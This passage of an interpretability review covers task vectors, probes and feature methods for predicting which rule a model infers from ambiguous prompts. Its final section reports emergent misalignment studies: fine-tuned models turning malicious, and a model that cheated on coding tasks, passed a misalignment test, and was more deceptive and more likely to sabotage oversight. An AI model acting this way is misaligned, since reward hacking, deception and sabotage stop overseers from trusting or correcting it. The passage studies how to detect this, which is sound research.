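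The team then looked for the missing information in a task that turns a description of a car into a short record of its colour, city and model. They compared injecting a single vector at the arrow before the record with injecting, at each step of the record, the activation from the matching step in a demonstration's output. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

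| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | A separate vector for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| the field name "color" | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| the car's colour | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| the field name "city" | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| the car's city | 54% | 55% | 93% |
| the field name "model" | 4% | 4% | 42% |
| the car's model | 39% | 39% | 83% |

The field names are the same in every record, so the vectors for the steps that produce them might just store the next word. The values are better evidence of a rule because they can differ between records. In one example, the demonstration described a green car in Berlin, and its activations helped the model write "gray" and the beginning of "Vancouver" for a different car. Those activations must have carried something like "give the colour now" or "give the city now".

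The single vector made almost no difference, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the table omits the record's opening bracket. That bracket is the token directly after the arrow, so the vector may have helped the model predict it. Even so, one vector was clearly not enough for the whole task, as with the counting tasks that transferred poorly in the Gemma models.

### Vectors that work but cannot be read

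The opposite problem arises when a vector works but the usual tools reveal nothing in it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* compares injection with the logit lens on all 72 combinations of its 12 tasks and six models. It counts a vector as working if accuracy exceeds 10%, and an answer as readable if, at any layer, the correct token is among the lens's top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases.

| | Vector works | Vector fails |
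|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Injection often worked where the logit lens could not read the answer. This was more common than the pattern the author had expected, in which the answer is readable but injection fails. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, injecting a vector at layer 4 led the model to name the right capital city 88% of the time, but the logit lens found the capital in at most 5.6% of cases, even at the last layer.

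The paper isn't consistent about these counts. Its follow-up uses the tuned lens, a version of the lens with a trained correction for each layer. The follow-up starts from 14 unreadable cases instead of 10 and makes only one of them readable. At least one of the four extra cases involves reversing a sentence's sentiment, a task that the main comparison scores by a separate criterion. The paper also states that injection did at least as well as the lens for every task on every model, but the three combinations where the answer was readable and the vector failed contradict this.

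A more serious limitation is that the lens and the vector were tested on different states of the model. For the main comparison, the author applied the lens to prompts with neither demonstrations nor an injected vector. A failure there means only that the model was not visibly heading for the right answer on its own. The lens might still have revealed the answer once the vector had taken effect.

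The author therefore also applied the lens after injection. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the share of readable answers for the colours of objects rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama and Gemma, the share hardly changed for the tasks that had been unreadable before. For capital cities in the base Llama model, the highest share was 7.8%.

The scoring may explain part of this result. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token, so if the model answers correctly 88% of the time, the capital should normally appear there. But the accuracy test counts an answer as correct if it appears anywhere in an output of up to five tokens, while the lens shows only the next token. If the model writes a few other words before "Nairobi", the test would still count the answer as correct, but the capital would not show up in the lens.

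A more powerful decoder can have the opposite problem and appear to find information that isn't there. For the colours of objects, the study's nonlinear probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. A control probe trained on randomly reassigned colours did at least as well (88–99%), because there are so few common colours that ten guesses usually include the right one. A probe that chooses between only two rules needs a similar control.

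All these tools look for a particular query's answer, such as "Nairobi", not the rule that leads to it. So the results don't show that the rule is unreadable. A researcher could still compare the vector from "put → put, let → let, cut → cut" with reference vectors for copying and the past tense, without translating any of them into words.

The same paper also gives evidence that high similarity to a reference vector doesn't guarantee a similar effect on the model's answers. It extracted vectors from eight phrasings of each task, such as "The past tense of X is" and "Past tense conjugation: X becomes", and tested each vector on the other seven. Beyond what the task itself explained, the cosine similarity between two phrasings' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy. In thousands of cases for each model, two vectors for the same task had a cosine similarity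 above 0.80, but accuracy after the transfer was below 40%.

How well a vector worked on its own phrasing was a much better guide, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. Researchers should therefore check that a past-tense vector reliably produces the past tense on new verbs before using it as a reference for ambiguous prompts. Given the month-shift results, the test verbs also have to include disagreement queries such as "buy" and "sing".

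## What experiment would predict the choice of rule, and how close has anyone come?

A direct test would extract a vector from a fully ambiguous prompt and use it to predict the model's responses to queries for which the candidate rules give different answers. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test. Three differently worded searches of arXiv found none, but they would have missed an experiment described only elsewhere on the web, such as on a forum.

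Two studies each cover part of this design. Wang and colleagues extract one vector per prompt, but their mixed prompts always include one clear demonstration for every two ambiguous ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* sorts demonstrations into an ambiguous pool and an identifying pool, and uses the same queries and number of demonstrations for both. Two Qwen models answered more accurately with the identifying pool, and the gap generally grew with more demonstrations. That comparison did not measure the models' activations.

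### The test

Let copying be rule A and the past tense rule B. The experiment has four steps:

1. Extract an average vector v_A from prompts that clearly demonstrate copying ("buy → buy") and v_B from prompts that clearly demonstrate the past tense ("buy → bought").
2. Extract a vector u from one fully ambiguous prompt, such as "put → put, let → let, cut → cut, hit →".
3. Find the point closest to u on the line through v_A and v_B. Its position is λ = (u − v_B)·(v_A − v_B) / ‖v_A − v_B‖², which is 1 at v_A and 0 at v_B. Also record how far u lies from that point.
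4. In a separate run, replace "hit" with "buy" and record the probabilities of "buy" and "bought".

After repeating steps 2 to 4 for many ambiguous prompts, the experimenter can check whether λ predicts the answers.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers each, with v_A = (4, 0) and v_B = (0, 3). Then v_A − v_B = (4, −3), which has a squared length of 25.

| u | (u − v_B)·(v_A − v_B) | λ | Closest point on the line | Distance |
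|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 18 | 0.72 | (2.88, 0.84) | 0.2 |
| (6, 4) | 21 | 0.84 | (3.36, 0.48) | 4.4 |

The vector (6, 4) lies 4.4 away from the line, almost as far as the two reference vectors lie from each other (5). Neither rule describes it well, which suggests that the model may have inferred a third. λ alone does not show this, since by that measure (6, 4) looks more like copying than (3, 1) does.

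In a real model, every prompt's activation will lie some distance from the line, because it also reflects the prompt's particular words. That distance therefore needs a baseline, such as the distances of individual clear prompts that were not used to compute v_A or v_B.

An advantage of λ over cosine similarity is that any component shared by u, v_A and v_B, such as one for the prompt format, cancels out. Adding the same vector to all three leaves both differences in the formula unchanged. A component that only some of the vectors contain, such as one for the repetition of words, does not cancel. Repetition would pull u towards v_A whichever rule the model had inferred, and it could also mislead a probe.

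So λ = 0.72 doesn't mean a 72% chance of copying, and 0.5 is not a natural dividing line. The experimenter has to use some of the prompts to learn how λ relates to the answers, then test that relationship on the others. If repetition shifts every ambiguous prompt towards copying by the same amount, this calibration will correct for it.

The test also needs prompts on which the model's choice varies. If the model copies after every list of verbs like "put", always predicting a copy is perfectly accurate and λ can't improve on it. Since Gemma-2 2B almost never produced the past tense from ambiguous information alone, the running example may be poorly suited to the real experiment.

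Ye and colleagues provide several other rule pairs. In one, the label shows either whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or whether the sentence begins with "The". In another, it shows either whether the input contains an adjective or whether the input is in title case. Their prompts include one demonstration that shows which rule applies, so removing it would make the prompts fully ambiguous. Before using these pairs, someone would have to measure how evenly current models divide between the rules.

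A drawback of classification tasks, however, is that the rule may stay at the labels instead of reaching the last token, so the usual check that v_A and v_B each produce their own rule is essential. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), another version of Zheng and colleagues' paper, suggests that where the rule is held depends on the task. For factual tasks such as naming capitals, transplanting the activations at the demonstrated answers also helped, but the effect peaked at a different layer than the effect of the last token's task vector. Zheng and colleagues infer that the information is first spread over the answers and later converges on one vector.

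All three vectors should come from the same token after the same query, because *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* treats an activation as depending on both the rule and the current token. Function vectors should also come from the same attention heads. The choice of model matters too. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports no success with function vectors on bare queries in Gemma 3, although task vectors worked.

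### A mixture, or an average of commitments?

Suppose 100 ambiguous prompts have an average λ of 0.5. Every prompt might have a λ of 0.5, meaning the model mixes the two rules each time. Or 50 prompts might have a λ of 0.95 and the other 50 a λ of 0.05, meaning the model nearly commits to one rule on each prompt, but not always the same one. If the answers follow λ, the average probability of "buy" will be about 50% in both cases.

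The individual values easily separate the two cases if the measurements are precise, but with real activations, differences in wording will scatter the values of λ. If the scatter is roughly normal, the two groups at 0.05 and 0.95 form separate peaks only if its standard deviation is below 0.45, half the distance between them. Above that, they merge into one broad peak around 0.5 that looks like a mixture. The experimenter can estimate the scatter from clear prompts, and reduce it by following each set of demonstrations with several neutral queries ("hit", "put", "shut") and averaging the results for that set.

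Even a precise value of 0.5 for a single prompt might hide attention heads that carry different rules, because a function vector is the sum of the heads' outputs. Projecting each head's output onto the line separately would show whether they do. If they do, an experimenter might be able to change the model's choice by disabling only a few heads.

Some evidence suggests that pretrained models can hold a graded state within a single activation. Balcells (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states, like those Shai and colleagues used. Linear probes recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state from the models' activations with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the process and model.

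Balcells also intervened on the part of the activation that the probes had identified. The models' predictions stayed about as good as without the intervention, while control interventions made them much worse. This adds causal evidence of a kind that earlier studies of belief geometry lacked for their pretrained models. But the uncertainty was about the current state of a process, which changes from symbol to symbol. It is still unknown whether models represent uncertainty about a fixed rule in the same way.

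### Controls

The experiment should match the output vocabulary of the two rules, because Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the set of possible outputs. If all the copying prompts contain present-tense verbs, the difference between v_A and v_B will partly reflect the difference between the words "buy" and "bought". Adding copying prompts such as "bought → bought" would reduce this problem. Pairs of rules like "choose the first number" and "choose the even number" make it easier to avoid, because they can use the same inputs and have the same range of outputs.

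**Held-out rule pairs.** The experimenter has to choose a layer and perhaps a set of heads, and with enough options, one will predict the answers by luck. Suppose 20 prompts are split evenly between the rules. A layer that predicts no better than chance has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If a model had 30 such layers and their results were independent, the chance that at least one did this well would be about 47%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the experimenter should still make every choice using some rule pairs and report results on others.

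One control shuffles the real vectors, so that each prompt's answer is matched with the vector of a different ambiguous prompt. If the predictions are just as good after shuffling, they reflect the model's general preference for one rule rather than anything about the individual prompt. Shuffled real vectors are a stricter comparison than random ones because they share the large component common to all prompts of the same kind. Another control replaces v_A and v_B with the vectors of two irrelevant tasks, such as antonyms and capital cities.

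**Injection scored by rule.** Adding u to a run on "buy →" should make the model give the same answer as it does after the full ambiguous prompt. The experimenter should record the probabilities of "buy", "bought" and everything else, similar to the margin in the month-shift experiment. Accuracy would not work as a measure, because a fully ambiguous prompt has no correct answer for "buy".

Another comparison uses only information available without access to the model's activations. The words in the prompt might predict the choice of rule by themselves. The output probabilities after "hit →" might also predict it, because the less likely words could fit one rule better even though both rules give "hit" as the answer.

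Recent work on detecting wrong answers suggests that activations often add little to the information in a model's outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to output information raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On another task, where the baseline was already close to perfect, the gains were 0.004 or less.

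*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found a clearer advantage for probes in one setting, where models judged statements about where an ant ends up after moving around a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the models' own output preference scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the models to follow without writing out the steps, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, so there was almost no hidden information for the probe to find. When models wrote free answers, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as probes.

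These studies concern whether an answer is correct, which is a different question from which rule a model will apply.

### Why not just pose the disagreement query?

Adding "buy →" to the ambiguous prompt takes one run and shows what the model does, without reference vectors or calibration. Extracting v_A and v_B requires knowing both rules, and someone who knows both can usually find a query on which they differ.

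This objection is hard to answer for short prompts like the ones used in this field. The vectors might still explain how the model chooses a rule, which is of scientific interest, but running the disagreement query is a more direct way to find out what the model will do. The vectors could have practical value if the disagreement query is unknown or if nobody can safely run it.

Suppose an agent has seen examples of file deletion that fit both "delete temporary files" and "delete old files". Testing it on an old file that isn't temporary could destroy something important. Even then, testing it in a simulated folder would probably be more reliable than examining a vector.

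When the query is unknown, a large distance from the line can indicate that neither candidate rule fits, even if the experimenter doesn't know the third rule. The distance can't identify that rule, and unusual wording could also cause it. But it is a reason to test more varied queries than the ones that separate A from B.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that existing tests can miss failures nobody thought to look for, and that studying a model's internals might suggest which inputs to test. In one of its examples, on gender in machine translation, an explanation based on gender itself and one based on profession as a stand-in for gender were equally reproducible. Only disagreement queries, inputs on which the two explanations predict different behaviour, could decide between them. On this view, interpretation helps researchers find such queries,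 and the model's answers then test the interpretation.

That requires a method that can generate a rule the researcher had not thought of. Comparing u with v_A and v_B cannot do this, but two newer approaches might.

### Breaking a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary entries, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers identify these concepts by looking at the texts that activate each feature most. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to task vectors, mainly in Gemma-1 2B.

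Decomposing the task vectors directly with the autoencoder worked badly. The decomposition typically had more than ten active features, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector was less effective than the original. One reason is that a task vector averages activations from many prompts, while the autoencoder was trained on single activations.

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore developed a cleaning procedure. It starts with the direct decomposition and injects the rebuilt vector into prompts without demonstrations. It then adjusts the feature weights θ to minimise

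loss = −log P(correct answers) + c‖θ‖₁

The last term penalises the total size of the weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty. In Gemma-1 2B, the procedure removed about 70% of the active features while preserving or improving the vector's effect on the task.

Many of the remaining features were most active in ordinary text just before a word that completes the task. In "hot and cold", for instance, an antonym feature responds to "and". In prompts with demonstrations, 90% of these "task-execution" features' activation fell on the arrows. When the team injected the features separately, most improved only one task, though translation tasks shared a general feature and needed another one for the language.

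An experimenter could examine these features on an ambiguous prompt without choosing two rules in advance. If the past-participle feature were active at the final arrow, the model might have inferred a rule the experimenter had overlooked.

The cleaning step is a problem because its loss requires correct answers. With "buy → bought" as a training example, the procedure will search for features that produce the past tense, regardless of which rule the model had inferred. With only "hit → hit", it can't distinguish the rules. The experimenter would have to find the features on clear tasks and then measure them, without cleaning, on the ambiguous prompt. Since u comes from a single prompt, direct decomposition may work better for it than for averaged task vectors.

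The team also found "task-detection" features, which are active earlier in the prompt, where a demonstration completes a task. Disabling them suppressed the task-execution features. A good test would be to give the model a fully ambiguous prompt, such as "put → put", and see whether the detection feature for copying, the one for the past tense, or both become active. That would measure what a single ambiguous demonstration contributes, a question the studies of function vectors have not answered.

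### Describing a vector in words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations inserted into their prompts. On tests of uncovering hidden properties of a model, these oracles matched or outperformed existing methods. An experimenter could give an oracle the activation at the arrow after "hit" and ask which rule connects the inputs and outputs.

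Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, need no question. One model turns an activation h into a short description z, and another turns the description back into an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises the training objective as

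J = E[1 − cos(AR(z), h)]

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The objective is lowest when the rebuilt activation points in the same direction as the original, so the description has to preserve the information that determines that direction. Both models start as copies of the model under study.

Either method could suggest a rule that nobody had listed, but ambiguous prompts are unusually difficult for both. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. Given an activation from the running example, the oracle might recover "put → put, let → let" and then make its own guess about the rule. Because it is a modified copy of the original model, it might guess the same rule for the same reasons, and so be right without having detected any choice in the activation.

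A description can also name the wrong one of two properties that occur together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses activations that an autoencoder describes as a model's belief that it is being tested. Experiments confirmed that these activations distinguish tests from real use, but activations that recorded only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have passed the same experiments. Similarly, an autoencoder might produce the description "the task is to copy the input" for an activation that records only that words repeat.

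Since the proposed test compares vectors, describing the difference between them may be more useful than describing u alone. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using analogies made by adding and subtracting the activations of words. The descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely the subtracted one, so they reflected the arithmetic. The autoencoders did less well at finding what fine-tuning, a further round of training, had changed in a model. They outperformed a baseline without access to the model's internals, but not the best existing methods.

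These weaknesses matter less if researchers use the description only to suggest a candidate rule. They can then construct and run a disagreement query for that rule, and a wrong description leads to one unnecessary test. For prompts with demonstrations, this is probably the best use of such tools at present.

### Rules that models learn in training

Training data can be ambiguous in the same way as demonstrations, and for training data researchers have made the kind of prediction that is missing for prompts. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules gave the same answer for every training string. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires correct nesting, meaning that each closing parenthesis comes after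 its matching opening one. "(())" satisfies both rules, and "()))" satisfies neither. The disagreement queries were strings like "())(", which have equal numbers but incorrect nesting.

All the models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, but they differed on the disagreement queries. The team looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, separated the positions that violate correct nesting from the rest. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most disagreement queries. Of the models that followed the rule on most of these queries, 68% had such a head.

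The team then tested predictors on held-out models. The table shows each predictor's AUROC for distinguishing models in the nesting group from the others (0.5 is chance).

| Predictor | Models with familiar training settings | Models with a new combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting-related head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

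With familiar settings, the number of layers and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) predicted the rule better than evidence from inside the model. The internal evidence was the better predictor only with new settings. The proposed test on ambiguous prompts could turn out the same way, with simple features of the prompt predicting the choice until the experimenter moves to a new pair of rules.

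Some of the heads that predicted a model would follow the nesting rule made the model less likely to follow it. When the team forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with the other type followed it more. In a separate experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions from data that fitted both a word-order rule and a sentence-structure rule. A particular head again predicted which rule a model chose (AUROC of 0.76), but disabling that head changed almost nothing.

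So λ could predict a model's answers even if injecting u failed to reproduce them, and a study should report both the prediction and the injection results.

Eighteen of the one-layer models used a third rule, judging the disagreement queries mainly by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule alone on ordinary strings, because it would have misclassified about half of the false ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from an early stage of training and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar data. No λ between counting and nesting would have revealed this rule.

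The study only partly avoids the objection that one could simply pose the query. To fit and check their predictors, the researchers needed many models whose answers they already knew for queries on which the rules give different answers. They also knew both main rules from the start, and they caution that similar analyses may be harder in larger models.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) makes a less precise prediction about a much larger model. It studies a known effect in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it malicious in general. One can view such data as ambiguous, because incorrect health advice, for example, fits both "give bad health advice" and "act like a malicious character". The model's answers to questions on other subjects distinguish the two.

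The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. Among 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. In the main set of models, the feature's increase after fine-tuning also perfectly separated the malicious models from the others.

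In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. At 5% bad examples, the feature's activation rose substantially, but the models scored 0% on a misalignment test of 44 prompts. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples when the training data was health advice, and at 75% when it was code. The feature therefore detected a problem at a lower share of bad examples than the behavioural test did.

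But the misalignment appeared in other models, which had trained on more bad data, so the result doesn't establish that a model trained on 5% bad examples would behave maliciously on a query the test left out. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks gives better evidence that the main test can miss misalignment. It also scored 0% on that test and had a raised toxic-persona feature, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

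The team acknowledges that the task was relatively easy because they already knew the behaviour and had prompts that elicited it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic-persona feature and three related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. Someone who didn't know what to look for might have found them by reading the list, but confirming their effect still required a test for the behaviour.

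Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open models, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares them with random directions. The directions therefore cannot merely describe a model that has already changed, although the researchers knew from earlier studies which behaviour to expect.
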